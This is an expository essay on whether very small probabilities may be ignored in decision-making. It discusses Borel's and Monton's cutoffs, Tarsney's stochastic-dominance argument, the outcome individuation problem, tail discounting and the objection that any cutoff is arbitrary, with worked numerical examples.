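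Nothing in the table singles out 50 as the point where a run becomes impossible. Someone who tosses a coin a few dozen times tonight can be very confident of not getting 30 tails in a row, and he won't feel noticeably more confident about not getting 50. If his confidence justifies treating the probability as zero, a cutoff of one in a billion is as justified as Monton's.

Another weakness of the example is that real coins may not be fair. Suppose that one coin in a billion has tails on both sides. The chance of getting 50 tails with a coin picked at random is then just over one in a billion, or about a million times the chance with a fair coin. Anybody who did see 50 tails should be willing to bet a million to one that the coin was double-tailed. The French mathematician Paul Lévy argued similarly in *The foundations of the calculus of probabilities* (1954) that if a thousand tosses split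 unevenly enough between heads and tails, we should not hesitate to conclude that something other than chance had caused it. So a person who feels sure that he will never see 50 tails in a row is sure about an event with a probability closer to 10⁻⁹ than to 10⁻¹⁶. Monton can stipulate that his coin is fair, but nobody has experience with coins that are certain to be fair.

### Why the two figures nearly agree

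Borel's terrestrial figure is only twice Monton's. Since they started from such different premises, the agreement might look like evidence that probabilities around one in a quadrillion are special.

The closeness of Borel's and Monton's figures is a coincidence. Borel divided one in a million by the number of people in the world. Monton didn't divide anything, but someone who tossed a coin every second for 80 years would have about a one-in-a-million chance of a run of 50 tails, so his figure is also roughly a millionth divided by a large number, the 2.5 billion seconds in 80 years. The results are close because the world in Borel's day had about as many people as a long life has seconds. If the person tossed only once a minute, the lifetime chance of 50 tails would fall to about 1 in 54 million, and the resemblance to Borel's calculation would disappear.

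The figures also measure different things. Borel's 10⁻¹⁵ began as a risk per person per day, while Monton's cutoff applies to one outcome of one decision. If all eight billion people tossed coins, a run of 50 tails would occur about every three days. Monton therefore can't defend his cutoff by saying that such things never happen, but at most by saying that they won't happen to him.

Lévy saw this limitation. He said that we can neglect a very unlikely case when we consider it alone, but that doesn't mean we can neglect all similar cases or repeat the experiment too often. However small a probability is, "its product by a sufficiently large number ceases to be negligible".

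### From "it won't happen" to "ignore it"

Lévy multiplied the probability by the number of trials. Someone making a decision may also want to multiply it by the stakes, which a forecaster can ignore. A forecaster who says that a fair coin won't land tails 51 times in a row will almost certainly be right, however bad 51 tails would be.

Now suppose that there is a button that pays a penny to whoever presses it. A machine then tosses a fair coin 51 times, and if every toss is tails, everyone on Earth dies. The forecast for a single press is the same as before: nobody will die. But the expected number of deaths is

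8 × 10⁹ × 2⁻⁵¹ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at $13.2 million. At that rate, avoiding the risk from one press is worth about $47, even if we count only people alive today. A cutoff of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ ignores that risk but still counts the penny, so it implies that a person should press. If everyone on Earth had such a button and pressed it once a second, humanity would last about three days on average.

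A defender of the cutoff can say that one press is harmless and seems wrong only because we imagine millions of presses. Bru and colleagues describe a betting system that is harder to dismiss this way, because it takes only one round and involves ordinary sums of money. Borel invented it in 1939 while working on the St Petersburg game. In his later version, Peter bets against Paul on a series of fair tosses. He stakes $2 on the first, $6 on the second, $16 on the third and (n + 1) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars on toss n, and he stops as soon as he wins. If he first wins on toss n, his profit after subtracting his earlier losses is exactly 2ⁿ dollars, which is the St Petersburg prize, but he has paid no entry fee.

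Suppose the two men agree to stop after 20 tosses at most. Peter has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ dollars on toss n, so each toss adds $1 to his expected winnings, for a total of $20. His chance of losing all 20 tosses is 1 in 1,048,576, and he would then owe 20 × 2²⁰ = $20,971,520. His expected loss is therefore also $20, so the game is fair.

With a cutoff of one in a million, Peter ignores the chance of losing all 20 tosses and the equally small chance of winning on the twentieth. This leaves him with a game that is worth about $19 and that he apparently can't lose. He should therefore be willing to pay Paul $18 to take a fair bet that could cost him $21 million. Monton's lower cutoff leads to the same problem with 51 tosses instead of 20, although Peter could then lose about $115 quadrillion, which nobody could pay.

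Borel doesn't seem to have used his scales to price gambles. Bru and colleagues report that he had little interest in whether to play the St Petersburg game, or at what price. He wanted to explain how a series of fair bets could turn into an infinitely favourable one. He answered that the series stays fair as long as the players fix a maximum number of tosses beforehand, and this holds whatever one thinks about small probabilities.

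To get from a forecast to a choice, we need a further principle, such as doing whatever is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best. Kosonen argues that the long-run case for expected utility depends on such a principle, and she describes a case in which the principle conflicts with maximizing expected utility. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until his next visit, and if it lands heads, he creates an unimaginable number of happy planets. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Pascal maximizes expected utility, so he accepts every time. But refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, and it is hard not to think that he should refuse.

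But the same principle implies that Peter should play his 20 tosses, since he will come out ahead 99.9999% of the time. It also implies that a motorist shouldn't bother with a seat belt on a short drive, and that a homeowner shouldn't insure against fire this year. One could avoid these results by requiring "overwhelmingly likely" to mean something much stronger, such as a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. That may be reasonable, but forecasting can't justify it, because a forecaster is already happy to predict that a one-in-a-million event won't happen. The justification has to come from what goes wrong when people ignore larger risks, and that depends on the stakes.

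Cournot's principle offers a more direct argument for a cutoff, but the argument fails for coin tosses. Lévy thought that probability theory connects with reality only through very unlikely events. If he was right, one could argue that giving an outcome a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ just means that it won't happen, which leaves nothing to multiply by the stakes. For coins, however, the figure of 2⁻⁵⁰ comes from multiplying chances of one half, which anyone can check by tossing a coin, and the difference between 2⁻⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁰ is the difference between a run every three days and a run every nine years if the whole world is tossing. The argument does better against the mugger, because nobody has a record of how often strangers who claim magic powers keep their promises. But the problem there is that Pascal made his number up, which would be a problem even if the number were large.

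Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't justify a particular cutoff. A physicist could replace Borel's limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ with 10⁻⁵⁰ without changing any prediction about a gas. But someone offered a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of a large enough prize should give up almost anything for it under Borel's limit and ignore it under a cutoff of 10⁻⁵⁰.

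## Tarsney: a cutoff derived from uncertainty about the rest of the world

Borel and Monton each needed a further principle to get from a forecast to a choice. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, derives a limit on small probabilities from a principle of choice that few decision theorists dispute. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), he argues that the limit depends on how uncertain a person is about the value of everything her choice doesn't affect. The figures below come from the August 2020 revision.

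### Stochastic dominance

Option A stochastically dominates option B if A gives at least as high a chance as B of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. In symbols,

Pr(A ≥ x) ≥ Pr(B ≥ x) for every x, and Pr(A ≥ x) > Pr(B ≥ x) for at least one x.

Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. One pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the other pays $2 if it lands tails. The first ticket turns out better on heads, but the second dominates because it is at least as likely to bring any given level of winnings. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, and only the second gives any chance of $2, so it is hard to think of a reason for taking the first.

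Most decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Tarsney makes the more radical claim that rationality requires nothing else, so a person may choose any option that isn't dominated.

At first glance, this seems far too lenient. In a choice adapted from the *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, Safe saves one life for certain. Risky has a 10% chance of saving 20 lives and otherwise saves nobody, so it saves two lives on average.

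| Lives saved | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 0% | 10% |
| At least 20 | 0% | 10% |

Safe does better in the first row and Risky does better in the others, so neither dominates. The same is true of any gamble that might save nobody. Considered alone, even a 99% chance of saving a thousand lives doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, and the theory would permit either choice.

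### Adding the rest of the world

Now suppose the person choosing cares about the total value in the world. Most of that total doesn't depend on her choice. This part includes the lives of people and animals long dead and of any beings on distant planets, and it could be negative if it contains more suffering than happiness. Tarsney calls her uncertainty about this part background uncertainty. Her choice adds one life, 20 lives or none to this unknown amount.

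For example, suppose we measure value in lives saved and the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides. If it is centred on zero with a scale of 100, its height falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100 lives away from zero, and half of the probability lies between −69 and 69.

What is the chance that the total comes to at least 1?

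1. If she does nothing, it is 49.5%.
2. Safe makes a difference only if the background lies between 0 and 1, where one more life makes up the shortfall. The probability of that is 0.5%, so Safe raises the chance to 50.0%.
3. Risky makes a difference if the background lies between −19 and 1 and the gamble pays off. The background lies in that range with a probability of 9.1%, and the gamble pays off one time in ten, so Risky raises the chance by 0.9 points to 50.4%.

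Safe no longer guarantees a total of at least 1, and no other option does either. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels and adds an option with a 1% chance of saving 200 lives, which is less likely to succeed than Risky but has the same expected value.

| Total value of at least | Safe | Risky (10% chance of 20) | Longer shot (1% chance of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 93.30% | 93.36% | 93.29% |
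| −100 | 81.79% | 81.94% | 81.77% |
| 0 | 50.50% | 50.91% | 50.43% |
| 1 | 50.00% | 50.42% | 49.94% |
| 100 | 18.58% | 18.80% | 19.03% |
| 200 | 6.83% | 6.92% | 7.20% |

Risky beats Safe in every row and at every other level. Safe increases the chance of reaching a given level by the probability that the background falls short of it by less than 1. Risky increases that chance by a tenth of the probability that the background falls short by less than 20. Because the background is spread so widely, the second shortfall is always at least 18 times as probable as the first, so Risky adds at least 1.8 times as much as Safe. Risky therefore dominates Safe, and choosing Safe is irrational.

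Whether Risky dominates depends on the tails of the background distribution. If the background could not be worse than −1,000, Safe would guarantee at least −999 and Risky wouldn't, so Risky would not dominate. A bell curve has no such floor, but its tails thin out faster and faster. Far enough into the left tail, a background that falls short of a given total by less than 20 almost certainly falls short by less than 1. Risky then adds only about a tenth as much as Safe to the chance of reaching that total, so it does not dominate here either. Tarsney's argument requires tails that thin out no faster than exponentially, a condition the Laplace distribution only just meets.

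### Why a longer shot fails

The longer shot gives a better chance than Safe of reaching high levels but a worse chance of reaching low ones, so neither dominates and the person may choose either. However many lives the gamble might save, it can raise the chance of reaching a level by at most p times the chance that the background falls short of that level, where p is the probability of winning. At every level from zero down, Safe raises the chance of reaching that level by about 1% of the chance that the background falls short. So if p is less than about 1%, the gamble improves the chance of reaching those levels by less than Safe does, even with an infinite prize.

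| Lives the gamble might save | p needed for a higher expected value than Safe | p needed to dominate Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 18 |
| 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 87 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10⁵² | 1 in 10⁵² | 1 in 100 |

The last prize is Bostrom's estimate of how many lives a future civilization might support. For modest prizes, the theory requires almost the same choices as expected utility. For enormous prizes, it requires a person to take the gamble only if the chance of winning is at least 1 in 100, and below that the person may take the sure thing.

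Tarsney proves a general version of each half of this result. Let Δ(x) be the long shot's chance of yielding at least x minus the sure thing's chance, ignoring the background. Let U be the total area between Δ and the x-axis where Δ is positive, and D the total area where it is negative. The long shot's advantage in expected value is then U − D.

A sufficient condition for the long shot to dominate is that U/D > r, where r is the largest ratio between the heights of the background distribution at two points no farther apart than the best and worst results of the two options. For Risky and Safe, U is 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 and D is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so U/D is about 2.1. The height changes by a factor of at most 1.22 over a distance of 20 lives, so the condition holds. Stretching the background brings r closer to 1. Any gamble with a higher expected value therefore dominates if the background has tails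 of the right kind and there is enough uncertainty.

A long shot with probability p can dominate a sure good of size s only if p > (1 − p) × m, where m is the highest probability that the background gives to any range of width s. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the prize. In the example, m is about 0.5%, so a gamble with a probability below about 0.5% can't dominate. The exact limit is about twice as high, because meeting the condition doesn't guarantee dominance.

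### Where one in a billion comes from

For most standard distributions, Tarsney gives a rule of thumb that is accurate to within about a factor of two:

limit ≈ s ÷ IQR.

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the interval that contains the middle half of the background's probability. In the example it is 139 lives, so the rule gives 0.7%, while the exact answer is 1%.

Tarsney's example uses a sure good of 10 lives and an interquartile range of a billion lives, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. He defends the billion later in the paper, saying that the range for the total value in the universe must be "at least on the order of" that size and may be very much larger. If the sure good is one life, the limit is one in a billion, the figure people quote as Tarsney's cutoff. That figure therefore assumes a sure good of exactly one life and the narrowest range he finds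 believable.

| Sure good | IQR of 10⁹ lives | IQR of 10¹² lives | IQR of 10¹⁵ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One happy day | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| One life | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 lives | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |

The wider ranges are easy to defend. Tarsney cites estimates that imply more than 10²¹ vertebrates have lived on Earth, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. Someone who thinks the average value could be a millionth of a human life above or below zero is uncertain about the total by about 10¹⁵ human lives, before considering other planets. Her limit for one life is therefore about 10⁻¹⁵, the same as Borel's terrestrial figure and close to Monton's.

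Whether Pascal may keep his wallet depends on how much background uncertainty he has. The wallet is worth one happy day, or about 1/25,000 of a life, and he gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering. Suppose he counts his own happy days as part of the world's total. If his background uncertainty spans a billion lives, his limit is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so he may keep the wallet, however much the mugger promises. If it spans a trillion lives, his limit is 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so he has to hand it over.

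Tarsney accepts results of this kind. If a gamble that looks absurd turns out to be dominant, he says, we have found a much better argument for taking it than we had before. This reply is consistent, and the argument from dominance is stronger than the usual ones for expected utility. But his theory doesn't provide a limit that guarantees refusing the mugger.

The theory does better with sensible precautions. Fastening a seat belt takes four seconds, about two billionths of a life, so even with an interquartile range of only a billion lives, the limit is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The belt lowers the risk of death by 1 in 7 million per trip, far above the limit, so the motorist has to buckle up if he cares about the world's total. Unlike a fixed cutoff, the theory gives him the same answer for one trip and for a lifetime of driving. Over 40,000 trips, the time spent and the risk removed both grow about 40,000-fold,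 and the limit grows in proportion to the time.

### How much the distribution matters

Tarsney checks how much the limit depends on the shape of the background distribution. He considers a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one life and a small chance, p, of saving 2,000. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.025%. With a Laplace background that puts 95% of the probability between −500 and 500, the gamble dominates doing nothing only if p is above 0.30%. With a Cauchy background, which has much heavier tails, and the same 95% range, p has to be above 0.95%. The change in shape therefore raises the limit by a factor of about three, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the background's width.

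If the background uncertainty follows a bell curve, a gamble that might turn out worse than the sure good can never dominate it. All such gambles are then optional, including a 99% chance of saving a thousand lives.

Tarsney has good reasons to reject the bell curve. A person who used it would have to think that, far out in the tails, one total is vastly more probable than another that differs by a single life, and nobody has evidence for such fine distinctions. Cosmologists also know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, and therefore of none on the number of beings in it. Finally, if a person is unsure which distribution is right but gives some credence to one with heavy tails, their overall distribution will have heavy tails too.

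The rule of thumb can also fail if the background has a narrow spike. Suppose someone is 10% confident that the total lies in a particular range one million lives wide. Within that range, some interval one life wide must have a probability of at least one in 10 million. By the necessary condition, her limit for a sure good of one life can't be much lower than that, even if she spreads the other 90% of her credence over a range 10¹⁵ lives wide.

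Two other assumptions are harder to check. The first is that the background is independent of the choice and its outcome. This may not hold for a donor who is considering helping insects but doubts that they feel anything, because whether they do affects both the good she might achieve and the value of the background. The second is that the background is finite, or at least comparable between options. Tarsney admits that the universe may well be infinite but says little about that case, except that it causes at least as much trouble for expected utility.

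### Permission to refuse

Below the limit, a person may either take the gamble or decline it. Tarsney thinks this matches our intuitions, because what bothers people about long shots is being obliged to take them. But Monton wanted a cutoff to rule out ruining oneself on long shots, and neither Tarsney's limit nor Smith's threshold does this.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that a general duty to refuse the long shot is too strong, because it conflicts with three principles that are hard to give up: preferences should not run in a circle, a person should respect a minimal form of dominance, and any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney recommends a middle position in which a person may have no preference between the sure good and the long shot.

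The leniency has drawn criticism. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value with stochastic dominance altogether, but accepts dominance as a fallback when expected values can't rank the options. In the St Petersburg game, for example, adding a dollar to every prize leaves the expected winnings infinite, but the improved game dominates the original.

A commenter on the *Layman's Summary* objected to the role of background uncertainty in Tarsney's theory. Losing 10 units for certain is obviously better than a 50% chance of losing 10²⁰, and this would be just as obvious to someone who knew everything about the rest of the world. But the theory forbids the second option only when there is enough background uncertainty. So it seems to give the wrong reason for its verdict, even when the verdict is correct.

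Background uncertainty also makes a person's duties depend on remote facts. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) counts this among the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism, since the ranking of two options can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Suppose a woman can save one life for certain or take a one-in-100-billion chance of saving 10⁵². While her background uncertainty spans a trillion lives, she must take the gamble. If astronomers then narrow her uncertainty to a billion lives by proving that there is no life on other planets, she may save the one life instead.

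Buffon's cutoff had a similar problem, since it fell when medicine improved. But Tarsney can explain why the remote fact matters. While the woman's uncertainty is wide, the gamble makes total value more likely to reach any given level. This stops being true once her uncertainty narrows.

This explanation works only for people who care about the total. Tarsney says that this includes people who also care about promises and friendships, because few of them would give such things a weight anywhere near a billion lives. It doesn't include a donor who cares about how much good she herself does. Her calculation leaves out the background, so she is left with the first table, in which neither option dominates. Tarsney replies in the 2023 paper that what ultimately matters is how well things turn out, not the difference we make. If the donor disagrees, his theory lets her refuse the mugger, but it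 also lets her save one life instead of taking a 99% chance of saving a thousand.

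## What the probability is a probability of

Tarsney's limit has one advantage over a fixed cutoff because it depends on the chance of reaching each level of total value, which stays the same however finely a person divides up the possibilities. Before applying a fixed cutoff such as 1 in 10,000 or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, a person has to decide what counts as a single outcome, and the same danger can fall above or below the cutoff depending on that decision.

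### One asteroid, many outcomes

Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem and illustrates it with asteroids. She cites estimates that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide has a 1 in 150 million chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years, and that such an impact would have at least a 1% chance of killing everyone. That makes the risk of extinction about 1 in 15 billion. One could treat extinction by asteroid this century as a single outcome. But one could also treat extinction by an impact between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 as one outcome, extinction by an impact in the following hour as another, and so on. If the risk is the same at all times, it divides like this:

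| Period | Chance of extinction in each period | Does it count with a cutoff of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| Year | 6.7 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes |
| Day | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Yes |
| Hour | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | No |

Two people can agree about the asteroid and both use Monton's cutoff, yet the one who thinks in days will take the risk into account and the one who thinks in hours will ignore it. Dividing time into even shorter periods can lead people to ignore much larger dangers. If humanity had a 50% chance of going extinct this century, the chance of it happening in any given millionth of a second would be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is also below Monton's cutoff.

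Naive discounting can't value a gamble when every outcome falls below the cutoff. Suppose a million tickets carry a million different prizes, from $1,000,001 to $2,000,000 in steps of a dollar, and somebody may draw one ticket for free. Each prize has a probability of one in a million, so a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 excludes them all. Both sums in the naive discounting formula are then empty, and the ticket's value is zero divided by zero, even though every ticket wins more than a million dollars.

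### Grouping outcomes by value

The obvious reply is that the hour of an impact is an irrelevant detail. Kosonen considers a principle that would remove such details by treating two outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. Someone who doesn't care whether he wins a dollar or an apple would count winning either as the same outcome and add the two probabilities. This works for a lottery whose tickets differ in colour but all win the same prize.

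The principle doesn't work when nearby outcomes differ slightly in value, as the million prizes do, and it doesn't help with the asteroid either. If extinction comes an hour later, eight billion people get another hour, or more than 900,000 years of life in total. That extra life has value, so the principle treats the two extinctions as different outcomes. Kosonen points out that a person could then ignore every possible extinction, however high the total risk, which she calls absurd. The philosopher John Broome has a stricter principle, which separates outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one of them. His principle also separates the two extinctions, because it is rational to prefer the extra hour.

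Beckstead and Thomas show that the same problem arises with ordinary descriptions of outcomes. Suppose the devil offers someone who ignores small probabilities a 50% chance of ten years of happy life. That person should accept if "ten years of happy life" is one outcome, but should be indifferent if it covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability.

One could round the values off, so that outcomes in the same band are treated as a single outcome. With bands $10 wide, each band of lottery prizes has a probability of exactly 1 in 100,000 and none is ignored, but with bands $5 wide, all of them are. The result depends on the width of the bands as much as on the cutoff, so anyone who wants to justify a cutoff this way has to justify the width too.

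Another option is to lower the cutoff until some outcomes meet it. A cutoff of one in a million would work for the lottery. But no cutoff above zero helps if every outcome has a probability of zero. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a person will get a happy life of random length between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, although the prospect is plainly worth having.

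### Barrington's missiles

Lowering the cutoff also has a drawback when the number of outcomes is finite. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows this with a series of cases about military commanders. The cases apply the cutoff to states (ways the world might turn out to be) rather than to outcomes. Each commander wants to test a missile but has an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and so may fire only if the risk of killing them is small enough to ignore. The cutoff is 0.3%.

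Boris's missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building with 100 people in it. That is above the cutoff, so he may not fire. Doris's missile is just as likely to malfunction, but it would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each of these disasters has a probability of 0.2%, so Doris ignores both and fires.

Doris is right to list the two disasters separately because they are different, so we can't avoid this result by saying that she has described her situation badly. The number of buildings can also be as large as we like. If a missile had a 90% chance of malfunctioning and was equally likely to hit any of 301 buildings with different numbers of people inside, each disaster would have a probability just under 0.3%, and the rule would allow the test.

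Suppose that the cutoff falls as the number of states rises, so that Doris's cutoff is half of Boris's. She is then no longer allowed to fire, which seems right. But Barrington adds a third commander, Morris, whose missile has a slightly lower chance of malfunctioning, say 0.299%. He is allowed to ignore that chance and fire. Now suppose somebody offers him one of 400 different prizes if the test succeeds. Each prize has a probability of about 0.249%, so the cutoff has to fall at least that far for any of them to count. At that level the malfunction counts too, so the offer of a prize means that Morris is no longer allowed to fire.

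Barrington concludes that any rule that ignores small probabilities will depend on how people divide the possibilities. This is true of rules that compare each outcome or state with the cutoff separately, but not of a rule that first adds up the probabilities of similar outcomes.

### Removing a slice from each end

Beckstead and Thomas propose a rule of this kind, called tail discounting. Kosonen's version works as follows, for a cutoff t below one half:

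1. List the option's possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Start with the worst outcome and work upwards, removing probability until the total removed is t. If an outcome has more probability than is needed to reach t, remove only part of it.
3. Do the same from the best outcome downwards.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they add up to one again, and calculate the expected utility.
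5. If two options tie, choose the one with the higher ordinary expected utility.

In symbols, if r(o) is the probability that outcome o has left after steps 2 and 3, the value of option X is

TDₜ(X) = Σ r(o)u(o) ÷ (1 − 2t).

Here is an example with five outcomes and a cutoff of 1%.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Probability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | −5,000 | 0.4% | 0% |
| Small loss | −10 | 9.6% | 9% |
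| No change | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Small gain | 20 | 29.5% | 29% |
| Jackpot | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

The disaster accounts for only 0.4 of the percentage point that has to go from the bottom, so the other 0.6 comes from the small loss. At the top, half a point comes from the jackpot and half from the small gain. The value is

(0.09 × −10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.29 × 20) ÷ 0.98 = 5.

Ordinary expected utility gives 4,985, almost all of it from the jackpot. Naive discounting gives 4.98, close to tail discounting's 5. But suppose the small gain is really 50 slightly different gains, each worth about 20 with a probability of 0.59%. Naive discounting then drops all of them and values the option at −1.4, which is worse than no change. Tail discounting still gives 5, because splitting an outcome into similar ones leaves them in the same part of the ranking.

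Tail discounting also handles the other cases. In the lottery, it removes the ten smallest and ten largest prizes, which makes the ticket worth about $1.5 million. Neither Boris nor Doris may fire, since 0.1% of the malfunction risk remains in each case, but Morris may fire with or without the prizes. When outcomes form a continuum, tail discounting removes a slice from each end of the range.

Under this rule, a person loses control over which small probabilities he ignores, because the rule excludes extreme outcomes rather than improbable ones, and an improbable outcome may not be extreme. Kosonen applies this to Pascal's mugging. Suppose Pascal's cutoff is one in a million, but he also thinks he has a 5% chance of an afterlife twice as long as the 10¹⁸ happy days the mugger offers. The best millionth of his prospects then consists entirely of the afterlife. The mugger's reward ranks below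 it, so Pascal has to count his 10⁻¹⁶ chance of getting the reward, and he hands over his wallet.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a stranger effect, which arises because the rule ranks total outcomes, including parts that nobody can influence. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a distant galaxy contains a billion happy lives, whatever we do. We can either take a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating a billion lives here if that galaxy is empty, or create a trillion times as many lives, but only if it is inhabited. With a cutoff of one in a million, tail discounting chooses the first option. The larger number of lives would all come in the best millionth of cases, which the rule removes, while the 10⁻¹⁸ chance falls just below that millionth and still counts.

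One could avoid both results by ranking the differences an option makes compared with doing nothing, and removing a slice from each end of the ranking. The mugger's reward would then be at the top, so Pascal could ignore it. But people would have to agree on what doing nothing means, and Kosonen notes that a closely related rule sometimes requires preferring a stochastically dominated option.

### Cibinel's dilemma

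These difficulties may have a common source. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (another name for probability discounting), starts from lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none seems negligible. Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities needs a procedure for distinguishing these lotteries from cases like the mugger's. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility or produces circular preferences.

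Tail discounting gives fanatical verdicts. Tarsney shows this by comparing two choices, to which we can add some numbers:

- **Starting from nothing:** a person can have one extra happy day for certain or a 2-in-a-billion chance of a billion happy days.
- **Starting from an even chance:** he already has about a 50% chance of a billion happy days. He can have one extra day whatever happens, or he can raise that chance by 2 in a billion.

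In both cases, the gamble is worth two days on average, and he must give up one certain day to take it. With a cutoff of one in a million, tail discounting favors the certain day if he starts with no chance of the billion days. If he starts with an even chance, the billion days are no longer an extreme outcome, so the rule counts the whole increase and favors the gamble. It would also favor the gamble if the increase were 2 in 10³⁰ and the prize were 10³⁰ days.

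Monton objected that people who chase long shots will almost certainly end up with nothing. That isn't true of someone who has an even chance of a billion days anyway, but his sacrifice will still almost certainly make no difference, and he could go on making such sacrifices all his life. Tarsney expects anyone who objects to a gamble that starts with no chance of success to object to this one too. He also thinks that in nearly all practical cases there is already some chance of success. A voter's candidate usually has a fair chance of winning, and humanity has some chance of avoiding extinction.

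In an example of Kosonen's, a different procedure leads to circular preferences. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the cutoff is 2%.

| Number | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

The procedure compares two options at a time. It groups together the numbers that make no difference to what either option pays, and then ignores any group with a probability below 2%.

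- **A against B:** numbers 1 and 2 form one group with a probability of 2%, so they count. A is worth $20 on average and beats B.
- **B against C:** number 1 is a group by itself and has a probability of only 1%. Without it, B pays $10 and C pays $1, so B wins.
- **C against A:** numbers 1 and 2 are now separate groups, because C pays different amounts for them. The procedure ignores both. On the remaining numbers C pays $1 and A pays nothing, so C wins.

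A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Someone offered all three has no best choice, and a trader could keep charging him to swap one option for another. He could avoid this by dividing the numbers once for all three options, which makes B the best. But A beats B when only those two are on offer, so adding C, which he wouldn't choose, reverses his preference between A and B.

Cibinel argues that letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't help, because either the fanatical verdicts or the circular preferences return. Cibinel concludes that people must accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or doubt whether a general theory of rational choice is possible. That may be too pessimistic, since people could follow Tarsney and have no preference between the sure thing and the long shot, although this would permit them to refuse the long shot without requiring them to.

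### Putting the figures in the same units

The proposals for a particular number also disagree about what has that probability, and they rarely say so.

| Proposal | Figure | What has this probability |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | One man's death within a day |
| Condorcet in 1785 | 1 in 144,768 | The extra risk of sudden death in a week from being ten years older |
| Borel's human scale | 1 in 1,000,000 | One Parisian's death in traffic within a day |
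| Lifetime budget of 1% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One outcome ignored in one of 28 million decisions |
| Tarsney | 1 in 1 billion | The success of a gamble when the alternative is saving one life |
| Monton | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | One outcome of one option |

Listing these figures in order of size is like ranking salaries without checking which are weekly and which are yearly. Condorcet's figure looks about seven times as high as Borel's, but Condorcet was counting weeks and Borel days. Converted to a daily risk, Condorcet's figure is

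1/144,768 ÷ 7 = 1/1,013,376,

which is almost exactly Borel's one in a million. The agreement is luck, since Condorcet would have got a different number from a different pair of ages, but the apparent disagreement came entirely from the units.

Most of the other conversions need guesses. Buffon's figure covers a day and Monton's covers one outcome of one option, so comparing them requires an estimate of how many outcomes a person ignores in a day. A person who makes one decision per waking minute and ignores one outcome each time ignores about 960 outcomes a day. Dividing Buffon's 1 in 10,000 among them gives about 1 in 10 million each. If the person ignores 1,000 outcomes per decision, the figure is about 1 in 10 billion. Buffon's cutoff is nominally 200 billion times Monton's, but only about 200,000 times Monton's on the second estimate.

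## The objection that any exact cutoff is arbitrary

Buffon's cutoff is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and converting the units explains only part of the difference. Neither man gave a reason that the other would have to accept. Critics conclude that any exact cutoff is arbitrary, which can mean several things. They may mean that nothing favours one number over another, or that a trivial difference in probability makes an enormous difference to what a person should do if it crosses the cutoff. A third complaint is about how a cutoff is used more than how it is chosen, because the same number can lead to one answer for a town and another for the whole country. Most replies to the objection address only one or two of these complaints.

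### No number stands out

Risk analysts call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore, after the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The philosopher Martin Peterson asked in 2002 why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, repeat his question and agree with him that a specific limit looks like a mere convention.

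Some writers on regulation have looked for a less arbitrary cutoff. One suggestion is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, is natural and still causes lung cancer. Many man-made risks also have no natural counterpart.

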